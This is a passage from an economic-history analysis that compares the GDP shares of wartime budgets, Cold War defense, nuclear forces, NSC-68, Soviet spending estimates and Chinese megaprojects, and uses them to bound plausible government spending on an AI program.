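The conventional view is that living standards held up or improved. In a survey of the American war economy, Tassava describes substantial gains in personal income and frequent gains in quality of life. The military budget also paid for the food, clothing and housing of more than 11 million Americans in 1944, so some of the recorded war spending replaced ordinary household consumption.

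Higgs is probably right that the growth figures are unreliable. GNP rose 52% between 1939 and 1944 when valued at 1939 prices, but 73% in Harrison's later series. Using the lower figure and the matching military share of 39.9%, civilian output in 1944 was about 7% below its 1939 level, rather than 4%. Correcting for hidden inflation, which neither calculation does, would make the fall larger.

The military share of GDP is less sensitive to these problems than the growth rate, because it compares spending within a single year. In 1944, defense purchases were $97 billion and everything else in GDP came to $127 billion. If civilian goods would have sold for 10% more without price controls, the military share falls from 43.3% to 41.0%. If instead the government's prices overstated the value of military goods by a quarter, it falls to 38.0%. Correcting for the low pay of conscripts would raise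 the share. Reasonable corrections therefore leave the US share around 40%.

The dispute matters more for judging how the spending affected civilians. On the conventional view, a government that starts with enough idle workers and factories can raise its spending to 40% of GDP with little loss of consumption. If Higgs is right, Americans accepted a real fall in living standards even though the country started with idle workers and factories.

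### How much went to any one program

Wartime military spending covered everything that 11 million soldiers and sailors needed. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed economics and planning at the War Production Board, estimated that the United States produced $42 billion of combat munitions in 1944, including aircraft, ships, tanks, guns and ammunition. That was 19% of GDP. According to Harrison's 1988 paper, the United States spent about 2.4 times as much on munitions as on military pay that year, so pay was perhaps 8% of GDP. Most of the remaining spending, roughly 17% of GDP, went to food, fuel, clothing, transport, bases and civilian staff.

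Spending on equipment is the closest wartime match for spending on AI hardware. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross government fixed investment* puts defense equipment and structures at $38.1 billion in 1943, or 19% of GDP. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables* puts defense capital much higher, at 30.3% of GDP in fiscal 1943. The higher figure probably includes ammunition and other supplies that the forces used up quickly, which the national accounts treat as consumption.

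Individual programs were far smaller. The estimates below are approximate, because total costs are easier to find than costs by year.

| Program | Peak year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All defense purchases | 1944 | 43% |
| All combat munitions | 1944 | 19% |
| All military aircraft | 1944 | About 5% to 7% |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 1943 | About 1.1% |
| B-29 bomber | 1944 or 1945 | 0.6% to 1.1% |
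| Manhattan Project | 1944 | 0.4% |

The aircraft estimate assumes that planes made up 25% to 40% of munitions output. American factories built 74,000 combat aircraft in 1944, more than in any other year of the war.

Brookings found that the Army spent about three times as much on tanks as the Manhattan Project cost, which puts tank spending at roughly $5.7 billion. Factories built 39% of the war's tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943. If each vehicle cost about the same, spending that year was about $2.2 billion.

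Wellerstein estimates that the B-29 bombers built during the war cost $2.5 billion. Nearly all of them were built in 1944 and 1945. The cost equals 0.6% of GDP a year if split evenly between those two years, or 1.1% if assigned to a single year.

An AI project to build one very large cluster is more comparable to the B-29 program than to the whole war effort. At the B-29's share of GDP, it would receive about $170 billion to $340 billion a year in a $30.5 trillion economy. Equipping every government agency and military service with AI would be closer to the whole aircraft program, which covered dozens of models for several services. That program's share would be roughly $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year at today's GDP. The full wartime share would be about $13 trillion, more than Davidson's cap on global computing spending.

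In World War II, aircraft, ships and tanks competed for the same metals and skilled workers, and each got less than its advocates wanted. A government at war would also have to divide its resources between AI and other needs. An AI program could take a larger share than any single weapon did in the 1940s if leaders thought it would decide the war, but soldiers would still need food, fuel and ammunition.

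## Cold War defense budgets

From 1948 to 1991, the United States spent an average of 7.4% of GDP a year on defense. The Soviet Union, with a smaller economy, probably spent about twice that share. These budgets are the best evidence of how much a state can spend for decades, but like wartime budgets, they covered entire armed forces. US nuclear forces, the part most like a technology program, cost roughly 2% of GDP.

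### The American burden

According to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, defense outlays rose from 3.6% of GDP in fiscal 1948 to 14.2% in 1953. Most of the increase came after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The invasion won support for NSC-68, a rearmament plan, and defense spending almost quadrupled in three years, from $13.7 billion to $52.8 billion.

The table shows defense alongside other federal spending, as shares of GDP. Social programs include Social Security, health, education, welfare and veterans' benefits.

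| Fiscal year | Defense | Social programs | Interest | All federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| 1950 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% | 15.6% |
| 1953 | 14.2% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 20.4% |
| 1958 | 10.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 17.9% |
| 1965 | 7.4% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 17.2% |
| 1968 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 20.6% |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 10.7% | 1.7% | 20.2% |
| 1986 | 6.2% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 22.4% |
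| 1991 | 4.6% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 22.3% |

Later revisions to GDP lower the early shares slightly. The *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, from the fiscal 2025 budget, puts total outlays in 1953 at 19.9% of GDP instead of 20.4%. Defense made up 69.4% of those outlays, so its peak share of GDP becomes 13.8%.

U.S. defense spending averaged 9.6% of GDP from 1951 to 1971 and never fell below 7.3%. The wars in Korea and Vietnam raised this average only a little. From 1955 to 1965, when the country was fighting no large war, defense spending still averaged 9.4%.

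### What gave way in the United States

The government paid for most Cold War defense spending with taxes. Federal receipts fell from their wartime peak to 14.2% of GDP in 1950, still about twice the prewar share, then stayed between 15% and 20% for nearly sixty years. The United States therefore fought the Cold War with a tax system it had built for the Second World War. It also borrowed little relative to its growth, so federal debt held by the public fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974, even though defense took more than 7% of GDP for most of that time.

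The Independent Institute identifies three American defense build-ups in this period, in 1950–53, 1965–68 and 1978–87. The next table shows how the federal budget changed in each, in percentage points of GDP. The third row covers the change from the 1979 low to the 1986 peak.

| Build-up | Defense | Social programs | Infrastructure, energy and commerce | Interest | All federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
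| 1950 to 1953 | +9.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +4.8 |
| 1965 to 1968 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| 1979 to 1986 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −0.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 |

During the Korean War, cuts elsewhere in the federal budget covered almost half of the increase in defense spending, and taxes and borrowing covered the rest. Many of the cuts were easy to make because spending on benefits for Second World War veterans and aid to Europe was already falling.

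In the 1960s, social programs grew alongside defense, so the government had to pay for the Vietnam build-up with taxes and borrowing. In the 1980s, Congress raised defense spending while cutting taxes. Debt rose from 25% of GDP in 1981 to 47% in 1992, and interest payments grew almost as much as defense spending, partly because interest rates were high.

Between 1968 and 1979, defense spending fell by 4.8 percentage points of GDP while spending on social programs rose by 3.8 points, and total federal spending hardly changed as a share of GDP. Much of the tax revenue that had paid for the armed forces now paid for pensions and medical care, which are much harder to cut than veterans' benefits were in 1950.

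### What the Soviet Union spent

Estimates of the Soviet defense burden differ by a factor of eight. In 1989, *The Embattled Soviet Economy* in Air & Space Forces Magazine listed four estimates, shown as shares of GNP in the last four rows of the table.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, before its 1976 revision | 1970–75 | Under 8% |
| CIA, after the revision | 1970–75 | 11% to 13% |
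| CIA | 1983 | About 14% |
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defense minister | 1989 | 3% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader | 1989 | 9% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 1989 | 15% to 17% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group | 1989 | 23% to 25% |

The estimates differ partly because they included different items. The published Soviet budget hid most spending on weapons and research, which explains Yazov's figure. The Committee on the Present Danger reached the top of the range partly by adding items that it said others left out, including most military research, pensions and parts of the space program.

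CIA analysts could not trust the Soviet budget, so they estimated the size of the Soviet forces and multiplied by unit costs. To compare the American and Soviet militaries, they estimated how many dollars it would cost to reproduce the Soviet forces in the United States. To measure the burden on the Soviet economy, they needed costs in rubles. Ruble costs were hard to establish because planners set Soviet prices and kept most military prices secret.

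Noren reports in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion. About 90% of the increase came from new information on ruble prices and costs. The Soviet forces were about as large as analysts had thought, but they took far more of the country's resources to produce.

The higher estimate helps resolve what CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls the "GNP paradox". Soviet output was about half of American output and Soviet military programs were at least as large as American ones, yet the two countries seemed to spend similar shares of output on defense. Programs of equal size should take twice the share of an economy half as large. The United States spent 5.5% of GDP on defense in 1975, so the Soviet share should have been at least 11%, the bottom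 of the revised range. This check is rough because the dollar estimates valued Soviet conscripts at American military pay, which overstated the size of the Soviet effort.

The size of the Soviet economy was also uncertain. If Soviet GNP was a fifth smaller than the CIA believed, the same military spending would have been 17.5% of GNP rather than 14%.

The CIA had trouble estimating the trend in Soviet defense spending as well as its level. Until 1982, it reported growth of 4% to 5% a year. In 1983, it announced that weapons procurement had been flat since 1976. Noren says the new estimate met a great deal of resistance inside the CIA and the Defense Department because it came out during President Reagan's military build-up. Noren worked on the agency's estimates, so his account is not neutral. He and Firth later wrote the standard history of the estimates, *Soviet defense spending* (1998).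 Other writers published books arguing that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet build-up.

Forecasters can reasonably use a range of 12% to 17% of GNP for Soviet defense spending from the 1970s on. A CIA paper using 1983 data found that the share had been roughly constant since 1965, so the Soviet Union spent about twice as large a share of its GNP on defense as the United States did for a quarter of a century.

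### Did defense spending ruin the Soviet economy?

A heavy military burden does the most damage when the economy is growing slowly. In the CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* (1982), the agency's director questioned forecasts in which defense grew 4% a year and GNP only 2%. At those rates, if defense starts at 14% of GNP, it takes 28% of the first year's additional output and reaches 17% of GNP after ten years. In one 1982 CIA projection with slightly faster defense growth, consumption per person fell after 1985.

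There is good evidence that defense held back the Soviet civilian economy. In 1964, CIA analysts listed the military's claim on scarce scientists and engineers among the possible causes of slowing productivity growth. CIA director Richard Helms told Congress in 1968 that Soviet leaders were favoring defense at the expense of investment, which would eventually hurt growth. A 1983 study of Soviet industry also named the priority given to the military as one cause of its poor performance.

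The timing is weaker evidence that defense spending slowed Soviet growth. Soviet GNP grew about 5% a year from 1953 to 1975, and the CIA projected growth of only about 2% a year for the 1980s. Yet the defense share of GNP stayed about the same from 1965 onward, and industrial growth slowed most after 1975, just as weapons procurement leveled off. The 1983 study attributed the slowdown more to shortages of raw materials and energy and to congested railways.

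Moving money from weapons to factories probably would not have made the Soviet economy grow much faster either. A 1970 CIA paper found that new investment was producing less and less extra output, although economists never settled whether its model was the right one. In a simpler model that Noren uses as an example, output rises 0.25% for each 1% increase in capital. If the Soviet capital stock was worth three years of output, cutting defense from 14% of GNP to 7% and investing the difference would have made capital grow about 2.3 percentage points faster each year, and output about 0.6 points faster at first. That would have been a significant gain for an economy growing 2% a year, but it would have offset only a fifth of the slowdown.

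This estimate doesn't account for the quality of the resources the military used. If the best engineers and materials went to weapons, moving them to civilian industry would have raised output by more than their cost suggests. But in its 1979 and 1984 modeling, the CIA also found that the policies open to Soviet leaders could do little to restore growth without deeper reform. Defense spending probably made Soviet citizens a good deal poorer and slowed growth somewhat, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason the economy stagnated.

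### How much of the American budget bought hardware

Soldiers' pay, fuel and maintenance took most of the Cold War defense budget. DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)* gives a rough split for 1960. It measures defense investment, which includes weapons, construction and, in current statistics, research. This investment was $18.3 billion, or 3.4% of GDP. Military research accounted for about 1.1% of GDP, which leaves 2.3% for weapons and construction. The rest of the defense budget, equal to 5.9% of GDP, went mainly to personnel and operations.

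Today's budget divides in much the same way. The Department of Defense's *FY2026 Budget Request* included $194.7 billion for military personnel and $339.5 billion for operations and maintenance. Together these make up 63% of the $848.3 billion the department requested in annual appropriations, according to its overview of mandatory funding (2025). Personnel probably made up a larger share of these running costs during the Cold War, when the armed forces were much bigger.

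Wars raised running costs more than investment. Between 1960 and 1968, the defense share of GDP rose slightly because of Vietnam, but defense investment fell to 2.1% of GDP. The years from 1952 to 1963 are a better guide to sustained spending on hardware, because defense investment stayed between 3.0% and 4.4% of GDP and averaged about 3.5%.

### The cost of nuclear forces

*Atomic Audit*, a book from a four-year Brookings study, is the fullest account of what nuclear weapons cost. Its editor, Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, put the total from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or 29% of all US military spending over the period. Including future cleanup and dismantling brings the total to $5.8 trillion.

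| Purpose | Cost (1996 dollars) | Share of the $5.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, missiles, submarines and other delivery systems | $3.2 trillion | 56% |
| Defenses against nuclear attack | $937 billion | 16% |
| Command, communications and intelligence | $831 billion | 14% |
| Developing, testing and building warheads | $409 billion | 7% |
| Cleanup, dismantling and other costs | About $0.4 trillion | 7% |

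If nuclear forces took 29% of a defense budget that averaged 7.4% of GDP, they cost about 2.1% of GDP a year. Their share of the budget during the Cold War was probably higher than 29%, because Schwartz's figure also covers the Second World War, when very little military spending was nuclear.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the cost of ordinary forces to include, since many ships, fighters and artillery units could also use nuclear weapons. Schwartz assigned 15% of that cost, or $1.2 trillion, to the nuclear mission. Excluding that amount lowers the nuclear share of military spending to 23%, or 1.7% of GDP. But he suspected the right proportion for the 1950s and 1960s was closer to half, and he described his total as a minimum.

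Warheads alone cost less than 0.2% of GDP a year, about the same as the Manhattan Project's average. But in 1953, the government committed almost as much to producing nuclear materials as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. If that comparison adjusts for inflation, as Schwartz's other figures do, the commitment was around 0.9% of GDP, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. However, contractors would have received the money over several years.

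The Manhattan Project and Apollo stopped growing once their needs were met, but the nuclear arsenal grew well beyond what was needed. In 1957, the head of the Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and the United States already had about six times as many. Schwartz attributes part of the excess to how the government paid for warheads. The Atomic Energy Commission covered their cost, so the Army, Navy and Air Force treated them as "free goods" and had little reason to ask for fewer. If a government gave its departments free computing time, demand would probably grow in the same way.

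Nuclear forces now cost far less as a share of GDP. In 1998 they cost $35 billion, or 14% of defense funds. *Hidden Costs*, by the campaign group ICAN, puts them at 6% of US military spending in 2024, which would be about 0.2% of GDP. Some of this decline comes from narrower definitions. For example, a study covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Cuts Would Not Yield Big Savings* excluded cleanup, missile defense and forces with other uses, and found that the share would stay below 5%.

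### A ceiling for programs lasting ten years or more

The table converts the Cold War averages into annual budgets for a $30.5 trillion economy.

| What the money paid for | Share of GDP | Period | Annual budget today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US defense | 9.6% | 1951–71 | $2.9 trillion |
| Weapons, construction and military research | 3.5% | 1952–63 | $1.1 trillion |
| Nuclear forces | About 2% | 1948–91 | $610 billion |
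| Nuclear warheads alone | Under 0.2% | 1948–91 | About $50 billion |

Nuclear forces are the closest match for a long AI program. They depended on advanced technology, the government replaced them repeatedly as better designs appeared, and leaders believed that falling behind could be fatal. At 29% of the defense budget, they would have taken 2.8% of GDP in the peak years from 1951 to 1971. The Cold War therefore supports a ceiling of about 2% to 3% of GDP for an AI program lasting ten years or more, if the government sees a lasting military rival. A ceiling of 3.5% would match the share of GDP that the United States once spent on hardware and research for all its armed forces.

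### Competition with the defense budget

A new AI program costing 2% of GDP would be more than two-thirds the size of the US defense budget. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The United States Spends More on Defense than the Next 6 Countries* cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that defense spending will fall from 2.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.4% in 2036. The AI program would also equal almost a third of the money Congress appropriates each year for all purposes, which came to 6.4% of GDP in 2023.

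Supporters would justify such a program on national security grounds, so legislators would probably weigh it against ships, aircraft and military pay. The armed forces already want more money. *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit O-1* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), shows operations and maintenance rising from $355 billion in fiscal 2026 to a requested $431 billion. That increase alone is about 0.25% of GDP.

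Congress can still add money quickly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a July 2025 law gave defense an extra $156.2 billion, available until September 2029. This is about 0.5% of one year's GDP, close to Apollo's share in its peak year, but it covers several years of spending.

Raising defense spending from 2.8% of GDP to its 1979 level of 4.7%, a low point for the Cold War, would cover almost all of an AI program costing 2% of GDP without cutting existing forces. The revenue would be hard to find. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid grew from 3.3% of GDP in 1968 to 10.4% in 2023, when the deficit was 6.3% of GDP and federal debt was 97%. To spend on AI as it once spent on nuclear weapons, the government would have to raise taxes, cut those programs or borrow far more than it did for most of the Cold War.

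## What pushed states to spend more than a tenth of GDP

Democracies have rarely spent more than a tenth of GDP on one national effort, and when they did, the reason was nearly always a war. The table compares five episodes, and its fourth column gives the time from the trigger until military spending passed 10% of GDP.

| Episode | Share before | Trigger | Time to pass 10% | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
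| United States, First World War | Under 1% (1916) | German submarine attacks and the declaration of war, April 1917 | About a year | 14% (fiscal 1919) |
| United States, Second World War | 1% (1939) | Fall of France, June 1940 | About a year | 42% (1943–44) |
| United States, Korean War | 5% (fiscal 1950) | North Korean invasion of the South, June 1950 | About a year | 14% (fiscal 1953) |
| Israel | Roughly 20% (1972) | Egyptian and Syrian attack, October 1973 | Already above | Roughly 30% (mid-1970s) |
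| Ukraine | 3.7% (2016) | Full-scale Russian invasion, February 2022 | Less than a year | 40% (2025) |

In two of these cases, the United States raised military spending before anyone had attacked it. Its military spending averaged 11% of output in 1941, although Japan did not bomb Pearl Harbor until December. Congress had voted for a much larger navy and for conscription in the summer of 1940, after Germany defeated France. In 1950, the fighting was in Korea, thousands of miles from the United States.

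Israel's military spending had passed 10% of GDP around the time of its 1967 war and was already very high when the 1973 attack pushed it up further. Israel could afford the increase partly because the United States gave it $2.2 billion in emergency military aid.

### Ukraine's latest figures

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion on its armed forces in 2025. The government plans to spend a larger share of GDP in 2027. Its first draft budget gave defense 4.885 trillion hryvnias, or nearly 44% of GDP (UNN, *The 2027 draft budget allocates UAH 4.8 trillion for defense*). A revised draft raises that to almost 5 trillion, which the government puts at about 43% of GDP (UNN, *Downgraded GDP growth forecast and €70 billion in unmet needs*). Ukraine's finance minister said the state was putting "all possible internal resources"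 into the war (CNA, *Ukraine plans record defence spending in 2027*, 2026).

Ukraine can cover only part of the cost itself. The general fund, the main part of the state budget, expects revenues of 3.26 trillion hryvnias, about two-thirds of the defense budget. The finance ministry says it needs $52.6 billion from abroad, about a quarter of Ukraine's 2025 GDP. Subtracting that from the defense budget suggests that Ukraine is funding a military effort of around 20% of GDP from its own output. Allies also send weapons directly, which the prime minister expects to be worth at least 1 trillion hryvnias in 2027, or another 9% of GDP.

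Even a major war does not always push military spending above a tenth of GDP. Russia spent 7.5% in 2025 and Israel 7.8%. Of the 40 countries with the largest military budgets, only Ukraine spent more than 10%.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

Korea is the most useful of the five episodes for judging AI forecasts, because government experts had asked for a large build-up before the war started. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Communists took control of mainland China soon after. In January 1950, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of the review paper, NSC-68, which reached Truman in April. Nitze and Drew's *NSC-68* (1994) reprints the paper with its later versions and Nitze's account of how his group wrote it.

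NSC 68, a 1950 US policy paper, estimated that the Soviet Union was spending 13.8% of its national product on defense and the United States only 6% to 7%. It expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs and aircraft by 1954 to do extensive damage to the United States. It also argued that the United States could afford to respond, because nearly five million Americans were out of work and a growing economy could supply much of the build-up without lowering living standards.

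NSC-68 contained no budget because Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wanted the government to agree on the policy before it discussed the cost. Nitze estimated the cost at about $40 billion a year for four or five years, which was three times the existing military budget and about 16% of national output at the time. NSC-68 was therefore in effect a request to spend more than a tenth of GDP in peacetime. Leon Keyserling, Truman's chief economic adviser, thought the economy could support this spending if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials.

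Few others in Washington were thinking on that scale. The defense secretary, Louis Johnson, had promised Truman a $13 billion budget and saw the review as a plot to break it. According to Nitze, senior officers could not at first imagine an increase of more than $5 billion, which would have brought defense to about 7% of GDP.

Truman had already refused a much smaller increase in 1948, when Johnson's predecessor asked him to raise a planned defense budget from $15 billion to $16.9 billion after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* explains that NSC-68 would have forced him to raise taxes or cut other programs, and he expected to run for reelection in two years. Rejecting it outright would have made him look soft on communism, so he asked for a study of the cost. The committee that carried out the study met considerable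 opposition to the spending until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Council's *TWE Remembers NSC-68* suggests that without the invasion the paper might have mattered little.

In September, the committee put the cost at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. Truman approved the policy but postponed a decision on the money. In November, China attacked the American-led forces in Korea, and the Defense Department moved the target date for the build-up from 1954 to June 1952. Truman, who had refused in April to go ahead without cost estimates, approved the program on December 14 before the department had supplied new ones.

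By the spring of 1951, officials were preparing budgets under the threat of world war, according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. Truman had proposed a fiscal 1951 defense budget of about $13 billion. The final figure was $48 billion according to Drew and $58 billion according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* gives more than $60 billion for 1951. The sources probably differ because Congress added money several times during the year.

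Keyserling expected spending on all national security programs to peak at about 25% of output in 1952. He estimated this would require cutting production of cars and other metal consumer goods by at least 60%, and housing by more than a third. Defense spending peaked at 14.2% of GDP, partly because Truman slowed the build-up after the front in Korea had stabilized.

The government ran a surplus in fiscal 1951, and its deficits in the next two years were below 2% of GDP. These figures don't support Nitze's later complaint that the government had relied heavily on deficits to pay for rearmament.

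### Did the warning make any difference?

NSC-68 probably affected how much the government spent once the Korean War began, though it did not release the money. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the war at 4.2% of GDP in 1952, when all defense spending was about 13%. Defense spending had been 5% before the war, so the fighting accounts for only about half of the increase. Most of the rest went to strengthening American forces elsewhere and helping allies in Europe, as NSC-68 had recommended. The government might have done some of this anyway, but Nitze's group had given it a plan it could start immediately.

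The spring of 1950 is also a weak test of whether a warning alone can change a budget, because only eleven weeks passed between the paper's completion and the invasion. The paper stayed secret until 1975, so voters and most legislators never had a chance to respond to it.

The president also had some reason to doubt what experts told him. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 combat-ready divisions, but later found that only a third were at full strength. Acheson wrote that he wanted the paper to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", though Nitze denied that it was advocacy. A president who knows his advisers are trying to persuade him may reasonably wait for better evidence.

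Nitze got a second chance in 1957, when he helped a secret panel write the Gaither report. The report advised President Eisenhower to spend about $44 billion more over five years, or a little under 2% of GDP a year, on missiles, other forces and fallout shelters. The panel reported a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, when the public was already alarmed, but no war followed. Eisenhower rejected the shelters and most of the other spending. Defense was already about 10% of GDP because of the Korean build-up, and its share fell over the next few years.

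### Alarms that stopped short

British rearmament in the 1930s came closest to passing 10% without a war. Military spending rose from less than 3% of GDP early in the decade to about 7% in 1938. Winston Churchill and others had been warning about Germany for years, but the Treasury worried that borrowing too much would damage the economy Britain would need in a long war. Planned spending approached a tenth of GDP only after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, and it may have passed that level before the war began in September. If so, a warning backed by visible aggression against another country was enough to push spending past a tenth of GDP.

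Sputnik had a much smaller effect. It helped produce the Moon program, but NASA's entire budget never exceeded about 0.8% of GDP. The oil shocks of the 1970s led to even less spending. In 1980, Congress planned to spend up to $88 billion on synthetic fuels, about 3% of one year's GDP, but oil prices fell and the government closed the program in 1986 after spending only a small part of the money. There was also no clear enemy, because Americans blamed foreign producers, oil companies and their own government.

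After the attacks of September 2001, US defense spending rose only from 2.9% of GDP in fiscal 2001 to 4.7% in 2010, even though nearly 3,000 people had died, the enemy was known, Congress had authorized force with a single vote against, and the government could borrow cheaply. Congress also cut taxes during this period. Spending most likely stayed this low because the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did not require more. Al-Qaeda had no navy or air force for the United States to match, whereas fighting Germany or deterring the Soviet Union required thousands of ships, tanks and aircraft.

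Countries near today's wars and threats have also stayed well below a tenth of GDP. SIPRI reports that Poland, which borders Ukraine, raised its military spending from 1.9% of GDP in 2016 to 4.5% in 2025. Germany reached 2.3% and exempted most military spending from its limit on borrowing. Taiwan spent 2.1%, despite larger Chinese exercises around the island and a call from President Trump to spend 10%. Taiwan's government has promised 5% by 2030.

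### Pandemic relief

The US response to Covid-19 passed 10% of GDP in peacetime, if transfers count. Congress approved about $5 trillion in 2020 and 2021, and federal outlays rose from 21% of GDP in fiscal 2019 to 31% in 2020. The response showed that a modern government can borrow a tenth of GDP very quickly. The Senate passed the largest of the early relief laws by 96 votes to 0, two weeks after the president declared an emergency.

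Most of the relief money went to households, businesses and state governments, which decided how to spend it. Federal purchases of goods and services stayed near 7% of GDP. Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop and manufacture vaccines, is a closer match for a state AI project and cost less than 0.1% of GDP. Relief payments were also easier to support than a weapons program because nearly every voter knew somebody who received one.

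### Conditions that recur

Four conditions were present in some form every time a state spent more than 10% of GDP: people could see an attack or a war, the government named an enemy, the main parties agreed to pay, and the state could tax or borrow enough. The table shows which were present in each case.

| Case | Attack or war in view | Named enemy | Cross-party support for the money | Able to tax or borrow | Military effort rose to or above 10% |
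|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1917–18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States, 1940–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States after June 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Yes | With American aid | Yes |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | With foreign aid | Yes |
| Britain, 1935–38 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| NSC-68 before Korea | No | Yes | Never tested | Yes | No |
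| Gaither report, 1957 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Oil shocks | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| United States after 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Cross-party support did not require agreement on everything. During the Korean War, many Republicans opposed keeping American troops in Europe, and Acheson called the debate "as bloody as any in our history", but Congress still approved the defense budgets. The war probably created much of the cross-party support, so the four conditions are not independent.

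The 2001 case suggests a fifth condition, that the task must be able to absorb the money. AI might meet it more easily than most programs, because a government can buy more chips as long as factories can make them. But leaders would also have to believe that the extra chips would decide the outcome.

These cases are too few and too carefully chosen to support a firm rule. Three of the five episodes above 10% come from one country, and all five come from democracies. Dictatorships have behaved differently. Nazi Germany spent about a sixth of its national income on the military in 1938, before it had fought anyone, and the Soviet Union stayed above 10% for decades of the Cold War. A government that does not need voters' consent can apparently spend this much without being attacked first.

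Five warnings that came before or without a war failed to move their governments past 10% of GDP: British rearmament up to 1938, the 1948 budget request, NSC-68 before Korea, the Gaither report and the energy crisis. These five failures cannot rule out even a fairly high success rate. If each warning had an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of all five failing would be (1 − *p*)^5, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 45%. A low rate is still more plausible, because historians remember the warnings that came true and forget many that governments ignored.

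### How governments have talked about AI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress, as its top recommendation, to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho report that the Department of Energy also compared AI to the Manhattan Project several times in 2025 and promised to help the effort succeed.

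Leaders of both parties appoint the commission's members. It named a rival but, like Nitze's group, gave no total cost. A program that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share would take 0.4% of GDP, while every effort in the first table took more than 10%.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 Congress had not appropriated the trillions of dollars he expected, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of his deadlines have not yet passed.

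Warnings about AI also differ from NSC-68 in that Nitze and his colleagues wanted the government to spend more, while many people who fear advanced AI want it to slow or stop development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a US national project would carry high risks of war and of losing control of the AI, and they prefer an international halt. A frightening incident could therefore raise or lower spending. Congress might fund a national project if people blamed a foreign government, or restrict AI companies if they blamed the technology.

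## Chinese state megaprojects

Most of China's famous state projects were small compared with its economy. The Three Gorges Dam cost about 0.1% of GDP a year or less, and the high-speed rail network about 0.5%. The Third Front, a secret campaign to build industry far from the coast, was much larger, costing about 5% of GDP a year from the mid-1960s even though China had not been attacked.

The table shows each project's cost as a share of China's total GDP over the same years. Annual spending figures are hard to find, so the peak shares are rough estimates.

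| Project | Years | Cost (yuan) | Average share of GDP | Peak-year share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, to the first test | 1955–64 | 10.7 billion | 0.9% | Perhaps 1.5% to 2% |
| Third Front | 1965–80 | 205 billion | 4.7% | 6% to 7% |
| Three Gorges Dam | 1993–2011 | 207 billion | 0.06% | About 0.2% |
| South-North Water Transfer, first phase | 2003–14 | 308 billion | 0.07% | Under 0.2% |
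| High-speed rail | 2005–17 | 2.8 to 3.5 trillion | 0.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |

### The bomb and the Third Front

The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that China's first atomic bomb cost 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices. Spending averaged 0.9% of GDP, about four times the Manhattan Project's share, mainly because China's economy was much smaller. A training run of a given size would also take a larger share of a small economy.

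The estimate is too weak to establish a firm figure for peak annual spending. If a fifth of the total was spent in one year, spending that year was 1.5% to 1.8% of GDP. The estimate also ends at the first nuclear test in October 1964, so it omits the hydrogen bomb of 1967 and the satellite of 1970. There is no reliable public account of the whole program's cost. The government set wages and prices, which probably made the recorded cost too low. China continued the program through the famine of 1959–61, even though GDP in current prices fell by about a fifth between 1960 and 1962.

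The Third Front began in 1964, when Mao Zedong feared war with the United States over Vietnam and relations with the Soviet Union were worsening. The government built steelworks, arms factories and railways in the mountains of the southwest and northwest, where invaders and bombers would have trouble reaching them. The economist Barry Naughton wrote the standard English-language account in 1988.

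China spent about 10% of GDP on state construction from 1966 to 1970, and about half of that went to the Third Front provinces. If they also received half in 1970, when construction surged, spending there peaked at between 6% and 7% of GDP.

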